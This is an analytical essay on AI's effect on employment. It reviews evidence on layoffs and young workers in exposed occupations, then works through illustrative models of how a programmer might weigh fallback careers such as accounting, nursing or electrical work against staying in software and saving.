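Companies increasingly say that AI is the reason for job cuts. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, and in total roughly 0.13% of the 158 million Americans on payrolls in late 2022. Goldman thinks AI is hurting employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service, as well as in parts of technology.

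A company's explanation for its layoffs is weak evidence of their cause, because the company chooses it partly to suit its audience. Investors would presumably rather hear that AI has made 500 employees unnecessary than that managers hired 500 too many in 2021. Critics call this kind of explanation "AI washing". The Frank paper notes that companies have cited AI in a growing share of announced cuts, even though most studies of firms and workers who use AI find little or no effect on earnings, hours or vacancies.

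Payroll records show that young people in exposed jobs are leaving their firms at a lower rate than before. If AI were causing many layoffs, that rate should have risen. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. The Frank paper also found that unemployment risk in computing rose after ChatGPT's release in a few states, including California and Washington, where many large technology companies are based.

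The 208,000 figure could also understate displacement, because a firm that only stops hiring has no layoffs to announce. Most of the decline in the payroll data seems to have come from reduced hiring. The count could therefore miss most of the jobs lost to AI, even if it includes many layoffs that AI didn't cause.

### Which occupations have moved together

Programming accounts for very little of the fall in employment among young workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations from their data, the relative decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations went from 19.3 percentage points to 19.0. Leaving out technology companies reduced it to 16.6 points.

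The table shows employment growth in exposed occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Age | Second most exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −16.4 | −19.3 |
| 26–30 | −8.7 | −7.4 |
| 31–34 | −5.8 | −3.0 |
| 35–40 | −2.5 | −3.2 |
| 41–49 | +5.8 | +1.7 |
| 50 and over | +1.7 | −1.7 |

In the most exposed fifth, the differences for workers over 30 are too small to distinguish from chance.

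Most of the fallbacks that programmers consider are in these two groups. The most exposed fifth includes accountants, bookkeepers, paralegals and human resources specialists as well as software developers. The second group includes lawyers, financial analysts, management consultants and personal financial advisers. Employment of young workers fell nearly as much in the second group as in the first, so a beginner who moved from the first to the second would not have escaped the decline.

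The decline was widespread among exposed occupations but not universal. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds rose in about 30% of the occupations in the most exposed fifth, compared with about 60% in the least exposed fifth. Employment also fell in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

Customer service is the clearest example of an occupation where employment has changed in a similar way to software development. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes monthly updates of the payroll figures, reports that both occupations have lost workers in their twenties and gained older ones. In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 20% since late 2022, with similar findings for customer service. The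 two jobs require different training and pay very differently, so a fault in how universities teach computer science, for instance, couldn't explain both declines. Among home health aides, whose work is mostly physical, employment has grown most for the youngest workers.

How people use AI in an occupation seems to matter as well as how much they use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work on tasks with its help. Young workers' employment fell most where people hand tasks over. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing tasks over had employment growth 8 to 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds. Accountants, auditors and receptionists are in the highest category on this measure. Where people mostly work with Claude's help, employment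 showed no clear pattern for young workers and grew slightly faster for workers over 40.

Choosing a less exposed profession has not helped much if the profession still requires a degree. In occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, young workers' employment fell overall, and exposure made only a modest difference. Exposure made a much bigger difference in occupations with few graduates, where young workers' employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. A young programmer would have found more growth in a trade than in another graduate profession.

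The records are less informative about a programmer who changes career at 40. The researchers grouped workers by age, and most 40-year-old accountants have been accountants for years. Their employment has held up, but a 40-year-old who has just qualified would compete for the entry-level jobs that employers have been cutting. They might do better than a 23-year-old because they have other work experience, or worse because they expect higher pay, and data grouped only by age can't show which.

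Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6% for the whole sample. Growth has slowed in programming and the usual fallback careers at the same time, and both have lost young workers, but few of these occupations have shrunk much overall. This is some evidence that these occupations share a risk for people in their twenties. For people over 35, there has been too little displacement so far to tell whether they would lose jobs in these occupations at the same time.

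## Where displaced workers could move, and at what pay

Most people who lose a job first look for a similar one, because they can do it with little retraining. For a programmer, that might mean web development, software testing or information security. But these jobs involve tasks similar to a programmer's, so an AI that displaced programmers could probably take over many of those tasks too. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) places all three in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI.

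Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, found the same pattern across the American economy, using GPT-4o's ratings of tasks. Automation and AI mostly affect clusters of occupations that need similar skills, so relatively few people change occupation and most of the effect is on pay. If accounting and financial analysis both declined, for instance, an accountant would gain little by becoming an analyst. A later version of the paper maps 306 occupations by the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they need, and Fan finds that workers substitute for each other less easily when their occupations need less similar skills. Few accountants would become roofers, so a fall in accountants' pay would do little to lower roofers' pay.

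### A network of occupations

Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2019), in *Automation and occupational mobility*, built a model in which a worker's chance of unemployment depends on neighbouring occupations as well as the worker's own. It works roughly like this:

1. Each of 464 occupations is a node in a network. The links between nodes show how often Americans moved from one occupation to another between 2010 and 2017.
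2. Automation reduces the number of workers that employers want in some occupations and raises it in others, while the total stays the same. The change takes 30 years, but most of it happens within about ten.
3. In each period, occupations with too many workers dismiss some, and occupations with too few open vacancies. A little ordinary turnover happens everywhere.
4. Each unemployed worker applies for one vacancy.
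5. Each vacancy that has applicants goes to one of them at random. The rest stay unemployed and try again in the next period.

In the fourth step, the chance that a worker applies to occupation *j* is

*q*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ*a*ⱼ / (*v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*a*ₙ)

where *v* is the number of vacancies in an occupation and *a* is the strength of the link to it from the worker's last occupation.

Suppose unemployed programmers have a link of 0.5 to programming, 0.3 to data analysis and 0.2 to project management, and each occupation has 100 vacancies. The share of programmers who apply to each occupation is proportional to its link multiplied by its vacancies, so 50% apply for jobs in programming, 30% in data analysis and 20% in project management. If programming vacancies fall to 20, the products become 10, 30 and 20, and half of the programmers apply for data analysis jobs. Data analysts then face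 more competition even though employers want as many of them as before. If data analysis vacancies also fall to 20, 56% of the programmers apply for project management jobs.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran the model with automation scores that Frey and Osborne produced before language models existed. Unemployment rose from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7%. When the model let workers move to any occupation, it rose only from 4.1% to 4.7%. The researchers suspected that the difference arose because neighbouring occupations in the network have similar scores, which traps some workers among declining occupations while vacancies elsewhere go unfilled. They tested this explanation by randomly shuffling the scores across occupations, and the results supported it.

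Two occupations with the same score can therefore fare very differently. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both had a 72% probability of automation, but in the model, long-term unemployment rose 19% among dispatchers and fell by about as much among pharmacy aides. A low score doesn't fully protect workers either. People who lose other jobs may have the skills to compete for childcare work, for example, even though few people expected computers to replace childcare workers.

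The model treats a 72% probability of automation as the loss of 72% of the jobs, which is a big simplification. It also leaves out pay and assumes that anyone can move to any part of the country. It keeps the links between occupations fixed, although a programmer who had little reason to become an electrician in 2015 might have more reason in 2030, so it may exaggerate how many people would be unable to move to other work after a very large displacement. On the other hand, it assumes that every lost job reappears somewhere else.

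More recent work uses scores for exposure to language models. Koca (2025), in *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, models workers who limit their loss of pay by switching to their next-best occupation, where they compete with the people already in it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) overlays exposure on a map of possible moves between occupations. It finds that management, office support, and business and finance are at the centre of the map and are also the most exposed. Workers in these groups have many occupations they could move to, but large job losses in these groups would also remove options for workers in other occupations.

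Technology can also make new moves between occupations possible. *Labor-Market Adjustment to Technological Change* (Dupuy, Raux and Signorelli, 2026) found that in France in the 2010s, more people moved between occupations whose digital skill requirements had become more alike. In the paper's simulations, this effect moved about a fifth as many workers as changes in employers' demand did. AI might have a similar effect. If bookkeepers and data analysts both spent their days directing the same AI agents, a bookkeeper could become an analyst with less retraining. But the two jobs would then presumably share more risk, because the next improvement in those agents would affect both.

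### Career ladders

Many programmers go on to manage other programmers. That work depends more on judgement and dealing with people, but automating programming could lead firms to automate more of it too. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) uses a large set of LinkedIn profiles to estimate what people learn in one occupation that helps them in another. In the resulting model, automating one occupation can lead firms to automate more of the occupations above it. A plausible reason is that if fewer people start as programmers, fewer later have the experience to manage software projects. Experienced managers then cost more, which gives firms a stronger incentive to automate their work.

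Young people can partly offset this by choosing different first jobs. In Gaur's model, such choices reduce the effect of automation on relative wages in the long run. But that helps a student much more than a programmer with ten years' experience.

*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about junior work. Automating it shifts earnings to later in life, which makes careers that depend on experience less attractive. Fewer people enter them, so the supply of experienced workers eventually falls. If the automation saves employers only a little money, the economy can end up producing less than before.

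Lower junior pay combined with higher senior pay is particularly bad for people who switch careers late. Imagine a profession that pays $50,000 a year for the first ten years and $100,000 after that. AI cuts junior pay to $30,000, and the resulting shortage of experienced people raises senior pay to $110,000. Someone who works for 30 years still earns $2.5 million in total, though more of it comes late. Someone who joins at 45 and works for 20 years earns $1.4 million instead of $1.5 million.

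Brookings describes a measure that captures this kind of loss, called "career value", which is the present value of what someone can expect to earn over a lifetime, given their occupation and local labour market. It includes earnings from jobs that the current one might lead to. The research is about robots, not language models. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that automation in some industries also affected workers in others by removing jobs they would have needed to advance. A programmer's fallback could likewise lose much of its value while its starting salary stayed the same.

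### Who is best placed to move

Manning and Aguirre built an index of how well workers in 356 American occupations could cope with losing their jobs. It gives equal weight to four things: savings that workers can easily spend, how well their skills transfer, how many jobs there are where they live, and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. Workers in an occupation that scores 97 are, on average, better placed to cope than 97% of American workers. Because the scores are averages, two people who lose the same job can still have very different prospects.

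| Occupation | Exposure (%) | Capacity to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 |
| Web developers | 64 | 97 |
| Software testers | 60 | 97 |
| Legal secretaries | 75 | 37 |
| Tax preparers | 62 | 30 |
| Payroll clerks | 50 | 15 |

Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million work in occupations, mostly clerical, that are in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. Computer programmers, accountants and financial advisers have good savings, but their capacity to adapt is only moderate among highly exposed occupations because their skills are specialised or more of them are older. Electricians and health technicians have low exposure and high capacity to adapt.

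These results are less comforting for programmers if AI displaces many kinds of knowledge worker. The measure of transferable skills is an average of how similar an occupation is to every other one, giving more weight to occupations that are large or that BLS expects to grow. It doesn't take account of whether AI threatens those other occupations. Consider an economy with only two places for a programmer to go. Accounting and electrical work each have a million jobs, and the programmer's skills have a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.3 to the second. If accounting is due to grow 5% and electrical work 10%, the programmer's skills score

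(0.9 × 1.05 + 0.3 × 1.10) / (1.05 + 1.10) = 0.59

If accounting instead lost half its jobs, the score would fall to 0.49. BLS assumes that technology will progress at about its historical rate, so the published index is closer to the first case than the second. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that very powerful AI could make whole skills redundant across many occupations, which would change the options of people with transferable skills.

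Savings would keep their value in that case. They are also the main reason exposed workers look adaptable, since exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings let people search for longer or pay for retraining, but there is little evidence that they lead to a better-paid job. Manning and Aguirre cite a study of severance payments worth two months' earnings, in which people searched longer but earned no more afterwards.

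### What earlier declines cost workers

The best long-run evidence comes from Sweden. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, compared workers whose occupations declined with similar workers whose occupations didn't. On average, the decline cost workers no more than 2% to 5% of their total earnings between 1986 and 2013, or roughly seven to seventeen months' pay over 28 years. They earned less while employed, spent fewer years employed, and spent more time unemployed or retraining.

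In the 2019 version, Edin and colleagues report considerably larger losses than average among workers who started near the bottom of their occupation's pay scale. The averages also include people who kept their jobs until they retired, because an occupation can shrink for years without many layoffs.

Losing a job outright usually costs more. In the research that Manning and Aguirre review, earnings can stay lower for over a decade, and older workers lose more than twice as much as younger ones. One study found that graduates' wages fell 20% after displacement, compared with 3% for high school dropouts, although another found that education reduced the losses. Displaced workers who moved to jobs requiring more skill recovered to what they would otherwise have earned within seven years, while those who moved to jobs requiring less skill never did.

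The Swedish figures are probably too optimistic if AI displaces most knowledge workers within a few years. Workers who left a declining occupation in the 1990s could often move to a growing one nearby, and they had decades to do it. The figures would be a much better guide if programming shrank by a third over fifteen years while other occupations grew.

### Pay in work that AI cannot do

Displaced workers who have to move further from their old work, into a trade or a caring job, would normally expect a pay cut. But AI could raise pay in those jobs. If it made designing a building almost free, people would build more and need more electricians to wire the buildings.

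80,000 Hours cites an estimate of how large this effect might be. Epoch AI calculated that people could do about a third of work tasks remotely, and that automating all of those remote tasks would multiply GDP by two to ten. Wages for the remaining tasks would probably rise by about the same factor.

How much of that each worker received would depend on how many people moved into non-remote jobs. If GDP doubled and workers in those jobs kept the same share of it, their average pay would double as long as their number didn't change. But if a third of all workers had lost remote jobs and moved into non-remote ones, 50% more people would share the money, and average pay would rise by only a third (2 / 1.5 = 1.33). A programmer who used to earn twice as much as an electrician would still earn less than before.

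The same two forces operate within a single trade. Suppose a city has 1,000 electricians who each earn $60,000 a year, so customers spend $60 million a year on their labour. For simplicity, assume this total doesn't depend on the number of electricians. The table shows what each would earn if the city got richer and more people joined the trade.

| Total spending on electricians | Nobody joins | 200 people join | 500 people join |
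|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $60,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| $72 million | $72,000 | $60,000 | $48,000 |
| $120 million | $120,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |

How many would join depends on what else they could earn. If a displaced office worker could otherwise earn $45,000, and training costs the equivalent of $3,000 a year over a career, becoming an electrician is worthwhile as long as it pays more than $48,000. With spending at $72 million, people would keep joining until pay fell to $48,000, which would happen once 500 had joined. Each electrician would then earn 20% less, even though the city was spending 20% more on electricians. If the local training scheme had only 200 places, pay would stay at $60,000, but 300 people who wanted to join would be unable to.

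Some of the extra demand could come from AI companies, which need people to build data centres. 80,000 Hours suggests looking for an apprenticeship in a growing field, such as data-centre construction. But many of these jobs will end when the data centres are finished, and workers can move on to other sites only while companies keep building.

Epoch AI also modeled what would happen if AI and robots eventually took over every task. Under the default assumptions, wages rise about tenfold, because the tasks that still need people limit the rest of the economy, and then collapse in the late 2030s when machines take over the last of those tasks. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely. Nobody can forecast the last 1% of tasks with much confidence, so the dates are little use for planning. But the model shows that pay in a fallback career could be very good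 for several years and then fall quickly without warning.

### Training, licences and physical demands

The obstacles that keep pay up in a trade also make it harder to enter. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change occupation over the next decade. Only about one in seven of them could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining and no loss of pay. Almost half would face large skill gaps, lower wages or the need for additional credentials. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential, and much of the growth is in health care, construction and management.

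These figures come from a model in which most of the declining jobs are in offices, shops and transport. If AI also displaced large numbers of programmers and accountants, more people would compete for the same growing jobs. Some of the barriers might then matter less, since employers can drop their own requirements, though not a licence required by law. A state with plenty of applicants has little reason to relax its licensing rules.

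An American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, and the degree a registered nurse needs takes two to four. Apprentices are paid, though much less than qualified electricians, while nursing students mostly pay tuition. 80,000 Hours advises against long training because the job market could change before it ends. A programmer who began a five-year apprenticeship in 2027 would qualify in 2032 and, in Epoch AI's default scenario, have about five years of high pay before the collapse.

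Pay could fall faster in occupations that people can enter quickly. Manning and Aguirre mention that many displaced clerks might move into child care, which has low exposure to AI. Most childcare jobs need far less training than nursing, so newcomers could push pay down within months. Nurses' pay would hold up for longer, because training more nurses would take years, even if applications rose sharply.

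Physical demands also rule some people out. Electricians climb ladders, crawl through attics and pull heavy cable, while hospital nurses lift patients and work nights. A 55-year-old programmer with a bad back might not manage either job, and would have few working years left to recover the cost of training. Displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 are already 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44, according to a 2017 study that Manning and Aguirre cite.

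## Choosing a fallback when the risks are shared

A programmer who trains as an accountant as a fallback benefits from the training only if AI takes their programming career and leaves accounting intact. The decision therefore depends on how likely accounting is to survive if programming doesn't, rather than on how likely accountants are to lose their jobs overall. A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Its probabilities and dollar amounts are illustrative and meant to be replaced with the reader's own.

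### The value of being prepared

Let *A* be the loss of the first career and *F* the loss of the fallback. The value of preparing is

value = P(*A*) × (1 − P(*F* given *A*)) × *G* − *c*

where *G* is the gain from being prepared if the fallback survives and *c* is the cost of preparing. *G* is smaller than the fallback's full salary, because an unprepared person would find some other work. If that work paid $45,000 a year and accounting paid $75,000, the gain would be $30,000 a year, or $300,000 over ten years. The model ignores tax and interest.

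Suppose programming and accounting each have a 40% chance of being lost to AI. If the risks are independent, preparing for accounting is worth 0.4 × 0.6 × $300,000 = $72,000 before its cost. If losing programming raises the chance of losing accounting to 80%, preparing is worth 0.4 × 0.2 × $300,000 = $24,000. A forecast for accounting alone would be 40% in both cases, but preparing is worth three times as much before cost when the risks are independent.

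If the course costs $20,000, the programmer comes out $52,000 ahead in the first case and only $4,000 ahead in the second. At that price, preparing pays off only if P(*F* given *A*) is below about 0.83.

Some people already have the skills for a fallback career. One participant in the Hacker News thread that 7402 started had painted houses professionally and could also tile, frame rooms and do basic plumbing. Such a fallback is worth having even if the work has only a small chance of surviving, because there is no training to pay for.

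### Where the shared risk comes from

If AI displaces programmers, that is evidence about what kind of AI exists. It might be general enough to take most jobs, or it might be good mainly at code. Suppose that once programmers are gone, these are equally likely, and that the chance of losing accounting is 0.95 with the general AI and 0.30 with the other. Then

P(*F* given *A*) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.625

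and preparing is worth $45,000 before cost, or $25,000 after it.

With these figures, the course is worthwhile unless the programmer is more than about 82% sure that an AI able to displace programmers would be the general kind. That much confidence is fairly reasonable if "displace" means nearly all programming jobs disappear, but hard to justify if it means only a third of them do.

The 0.30 also depends on which fallback you choose. Fan found that exposure to AI is concentrated in occupations that need similar skills, so an AI that was good mainly at code might still take a data analyst's job. If the chance of that were 0.70, P(*F* given *A*) would be 0.825, and a $20,000 course in data analysis would be worth almost exactly what it cost.

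### A fallback that lasts three years

So far the model has treated a fallback that eventually fails as worthless. But if accounting goes three years after programming, someone who is already qualified still earns an extra $90,000. To include this, replace the gain with an average over the years that the fallback might last:

value = P(*A*) × *g* × [10 × (1 − *p*) + *L* × *p*] − *c*

Here *g* is the gain per year, *p* is P(*F* given *A*), and *L* is the lag in years, up to ten. With *p* at 0.8 and a lag of three years, the fallback lasts 4.4 years on average, and its value before cost rises from $24,000 to $52,800. Even if accounting is certain to be displaced, a three-year lag makes preparing worth $36,000 before cost, and a 20-month lag would be enough to cover the cost of the course.

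The programmer has to qualify in time, however. Someone who starts a two-year course after losing the first career gets only one of those three years. Waiting does mean paying for the course only if it turns out to be necessary. But if accounting is certain to be lost after three years, preparing now is worth $16,000 after cost, and waiting is worth $4,000. If accounting lasts the full ten years, the figures are $100,000 and $88,000, so waiting gives up a much smaller share of the value.

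Waiting is riskier if many people lose their jobs at once, because they will all want the same courses. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy that can retrain only so many people at a time. It compares two cases in which AI eventually displaces the same number of workers. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slow case, and 4.4 years in the fast one. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8% in the slow case and 26% in the fast one. With faster adoption, queues for retraining are longer, and the people who finish enter their new occupations at around the same time, which temporarily lowers pay there.

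The 26% depends on the economy's training capacity, which nobody knows very well. The model also doesn't include workers who train in advance, who would presumably avoid the longest waits.

### The three views

The table expresses the three views of AI and jobs as numbers. The physical jobs are nursing and electrical work, which would disappear only once robots could do them.

| View | Chance of losing programming | Chance that office fallback follows | Lag | Chance that physical fallback follows | Lag |
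|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge jobs go together | 70% | 95% | 1 year | 40% | 5 years |
| Jobs go at different times | 50% | 80% | 4 years | 30% | 8 years |
| Most occupations remain | 10% | 30% | 4 years | 10% | 8 years |

After subtracting its cost, a $20,000 accounting course taken now is worth about $10,000 to a programmer on the first view, $58,000 on the second and $5,000 on the third. An office fallback is worth most to people who expect jobs to disappear at different times. It is worth less on the first view because the programmer will probably need a fallback but won't keep it for long, and less on the third because the programmer probably won't need one.

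The $10,000 is doubtful because it depends on a firm hiring a new accountant a year before AI could replace them. If no firm does, taking the course loses $9,500.

The 10% on the third view may be too low for some programmers, since people can lose their careers even in a growing occupation. *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (Papanikolaou, 2025) describes research on American workers between 1980 and 2010. When new technology raised demand for an occupation, the people already in it earned slightly less on average, while new entrants earned more. The losses were largest among older workers and those who were well paid for their occupation. A highly paid programmer of 50 might therefore want a fallback even if the number of programmers is likely to rise.

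### Office job, licensed profession or trade

To compare different fallbacks, suppose the programmer has already lost the first career and is choosing what to train for:

- **Accounting** takes two years of evening classes, which cost $20,000. It then pays $30,000 a year more than the job an unprepared person would get.
- **Nursing** takes three years of full-time study, which costs $175,000 in fees and lost pay. It then pays $40,000 a year more.
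- **Electrical work** takes a four-year apprenticeship that pays $5,000 a year less than the unprepared person's job. It then pays $30,000 a year more.

The next table gives the average gain over the ten years after the loss.

| Fallback | Most knowledge jobs go together | Jobs go at different times | Most occupations remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | −$8,000 | $76,000 | $166,000 |
| Nursing | $25,000 | $81,000 | $97,000 |
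| Electrical work | $100,000 | $142,000 | $154,000 |

Accounting does best if most occupations remain and worst if knowledge jobs disappear at the same time. It is a good fallback for a programmer who loses a job for ordinary reasons, or to an AI that is good mainly at code.

Nursing is safer than accounting on all three views, but the training is expensive. To recover the cost, a programmer who retrained as a nurse would need to stay in nursing until more than seven years after losing the programming career. An electrician would need under five years, because apprentices earn a wage. Someone who already had a nursing degree, or could get one cheaply, would need much less time than other new nurses.

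A licence alone protects less than nursing does, because one lawyer can sign off on the work of many. A programmer who retrained as a lawyer might face a risk closer to an accountant's than a nurse's, after a longer and more expensive course.

Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, also favour health care. They averaged five sets of exposure scores and compared the result with pay. Jobs in healthcare practice had the best combination of high pay and low exposure. They call this a risk-diversification approach, but they diversify across measures of exposure, not careers. Averaging may correct errors in a single measure's score for nurses, but it doesn't show whether nurses and programmers would lose their jobs at the same time.

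Electrical work looks good on every view, partly because the table leaves out how newcomers would affect pay. If newcomers halved an electrician's gain to $15,000 a year, electrical work would be worth $61,000 on the middle view, less than accounting. Some of this movement into other careers has already begun. Yoder (2026), in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, reports that the number of people aged 24 and under in registered apprenticeships rose 20% between 2022 and 2024. Applications to one teacher-training programme rose 30% in 2026, and its chief executive said many of the newcomers feared that AI would eliminate their previous jobs.

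Leaders at Ford and the workwear company Carhartt said AI would not change industry's need to fill 1.7 million skilled jobs a year (Fore, 2026, *Skilled trades leaders admit 'nothing is future-proof'*). Both companies benefit when more people enter the trades, so their claim is weak evidence that pay would hold up.

The table also leaves out injuries. *Should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?* (Alter, 2026) cites a study that found 105 over-exertion injuries that caused days off work per 10,000 full-time masonry workers, compared with 69 in construction as a whole. If the masonry rate is annual and stays constant, a bricklayer has about a 10% chance of at least one such injury in ten years. *We Can’t Weld Our Way Out of This* (Schwab Wangers, 2026) objects that people who tell office workers to learn a trade overlook the financial and emotional strain of switching. The model includes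 only part of the financial strain and leaves out the emotional strain.

### Leaving early for a trade

An apprenticeship is a full-time job, so a programmer can't complete one as insurance while still working in software, and usually has to leave software to prepare for a trade.

Suppose the programmer earns $120,000 a year, an apprentice $40,000 and a qualified electrician $75,000. Someone who leaves now for a four-year apprenticeship earns $985,000 over the next 15 years. Someone who stays in software until AI takes the job, and then starts the apprenticeship, earns $45,000 more for each extra year in software, because that year replaces one on an electrician's pay. If programming lasts another four years, the total is $1,165,000.

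A queue for apprenticeships reduces this advantage. Each year spent in a $45,000 job while waiting for a place costs $30,000 compared with a year as a qualified electrician. One extra year in software therefore covers the cost of an 18-month wait. A programmer who expected to lose the job within a year and then wait three years for a place would do better to leave now. So might a 50-year-old, who may find the physical work harder after a delay.

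Todd made a similar argument to Qureshi (2026) about students. He doesn't think a student who could become a consultant should train as a plumber, because the gap in pay is still large and may take a long time to close. He would instead suggest office work that is harder for AI, such as work that relies on social or management skills. For someone already undecided between college and a trade, he thinks AI has strengthened the case for the trade.

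### Staying in software and saving

The fourth choice is to stay in software and save. Unlike every fallback career, savings don't require anyone to hire you. The table compares a $20,000 accounting course with $20,000 in the bank, using the earlier example in which P(*A*) is 0.4 and P(*F* given *A*) is 0.8.

| What happens | Chance | Worth of the course | Worth of the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
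| Programming survives | 60% | $0 | $20,000 |
| Programming goes, accounting survives | 8% | $300,000 | $20,000 |
| Both go | 32% | $0 | $20,000 |
| Average | | $24,000 | $20,000 |

The course is worth slightly more on average, but all of its value comes from an 8% chance. The savings would still be there in the 32% of cases where both careers fail, when $20,000 would matter much more than it does now. A programmer who mainly wants to avoid running out of money could sensibly choose the savings.

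Savings also help in less extreme cases. Manning and Aguirre cite Danish research in which households that lost a job cut their spending by only 30% of the income they lost. Half of the protection they provided for themselves came from money they could easily access.

But if the programmer spends $4,000 a month, $20,000 in savings lasts five months. Saving $20,000 a year for five years would cover 25 months of spending. That is enough to top up an apprentice's wage for four years, but not to pay for a nursing degree and three years without income.

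Savings replace a smaller share of lost earnings for young workers because, as Papanikolaou points out, future earnings make up much more of their total wealth. If all paid work disappeared, a 25-year-old who could otherwise earn $45,000 a year until 65 would lose $1.8 million, and $100,000 in savings would cover less than 6% of that. A 60-year-old with the same pay and retirement age would lose $225,000, and the same savings would cover 44%.

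One contributor to *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* thinks the value of money jumps sharply once a person has enough to live on investments and never need to work again. Someone who spends $48,000 a year and can safely withdraw 4% of their savings each year would need $1.2 million. Few programmers could reach that in five years.

### What to hold, and whether it keeps its value

*How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) advises building large savings as a buffer against a collapse in wages. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives a reason to expect this to work: if machines do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people, labour loses its market value while capital keeps its value.

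Shares in AI companies might even rise when jobs disappear. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), most of which AI agents wrote from Chen's outline, models this. In its main example, a sudden advance in AI makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. Dividends from AI shares more than triple, while those from other shares rise by a fifth.

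These figures follow from the model's assumptions, so they aren't a forecast. The protection is also incomplete, because founders and early investors hold much of the valuable equity and some of the companies that would profit may not exist yet. Investors who want the same protection also push up the price of the AI shares that people can buy. Shares are a poor place for money a programmer may need next year, since they could fall sharply just before the programmer loses a job.

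Todd also suggests that long-term, fixed-rate debt could pay off in an economic boom. That may be true for someone with a secure income, but a borrower who loses a job still has to make the payments. A programmer who took on a large mortgage for this reason would need more savings and might have to sell the house before the boom helped.

AI could displace programmers while the rest of the economy does well, and a programmer's savings could run out after three years. People who doubt that savings will matter at all overlook this more ordinary possibility. A participant in 7402's thread, for example, planned to retire on savings and thought that if they weren't enough, things would be so bad that keeping a job wouldn't have helped either.

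Worried workers don't seem to be preparing in this way. In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) found that American workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income. Some may already have been short of money. The survey also distinguished saving from investing, so a worker who planned to buy shares instead of adding to a bank account could count as saving less.

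### How published advice compares

80,000 Hours recommends learning to use AI on real problems in one's current job, avoiding long training, saving more and staying "one or two steps ahead" of automation. The model supports most of this advice. A fallback skill that also helps in the current job adds little or no net cost. If a $5,000 project management course raises a programmer's pay by $2,000 a year, it pays for itself in two and a half years, even if AI never displaces programmers.

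However, the skills on its list share risks too. If AI no longer needed direction, skill at directing it would lose its value in software, accounting and consulting at once.

Repeatedly moving to jobs that AI has not yet taken also requires each new job to last longer than the training for it. It often would if AI displaced jobs at different times. If most knowledge jobs went together, a programmer who moved to another office job would probably have to move again before finishing the training. A contributor to *How much money should we be saving for retirement* suspects that being able to change direction quickly is worth even more than savings to someone whose job AI may soon take, but this is plausible only if there are still other jobs to move to.

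### Is software still a good bet?

The engineer in 2023 argued that software was a pretty good bet because AI would displace workers in every other career soon after programmers. The model partly supports that conclusion, but for a different reason. If AI displaces programmers and accountants at the same time, neither career is safer, and the better choice is whichever pays more before that happens.

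With the salaries used above, a programmer earns $45,000 a year more than an accountant while both have jobs. Once programming jobs disappear, the accountant earns $30,000 a year more than the former programmer. If programming lasts six years, accounting would have to last another nine for the accountant to catch up. An experienced programmer can reasonably stay in software even if accounting is somewhat safer, especially if they save some of the extra pay.

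The copywriter was in a different position, because a beginner may not find a job in software at all and would probably start on much less than $120,000. Even at that salary, a one-in-three chance of getting the job would add an average of $25,000 a year to the $45,000 alternative, less than the $30,000 that a guaranteed accounting job would add. Accounting jobs for beginners aren't guaranteed either, since employment of young workers has fallen there too. The copywriter would have had to compare the chances of being hired in each field, but the engineer's argument was only about how long the jobs would last.
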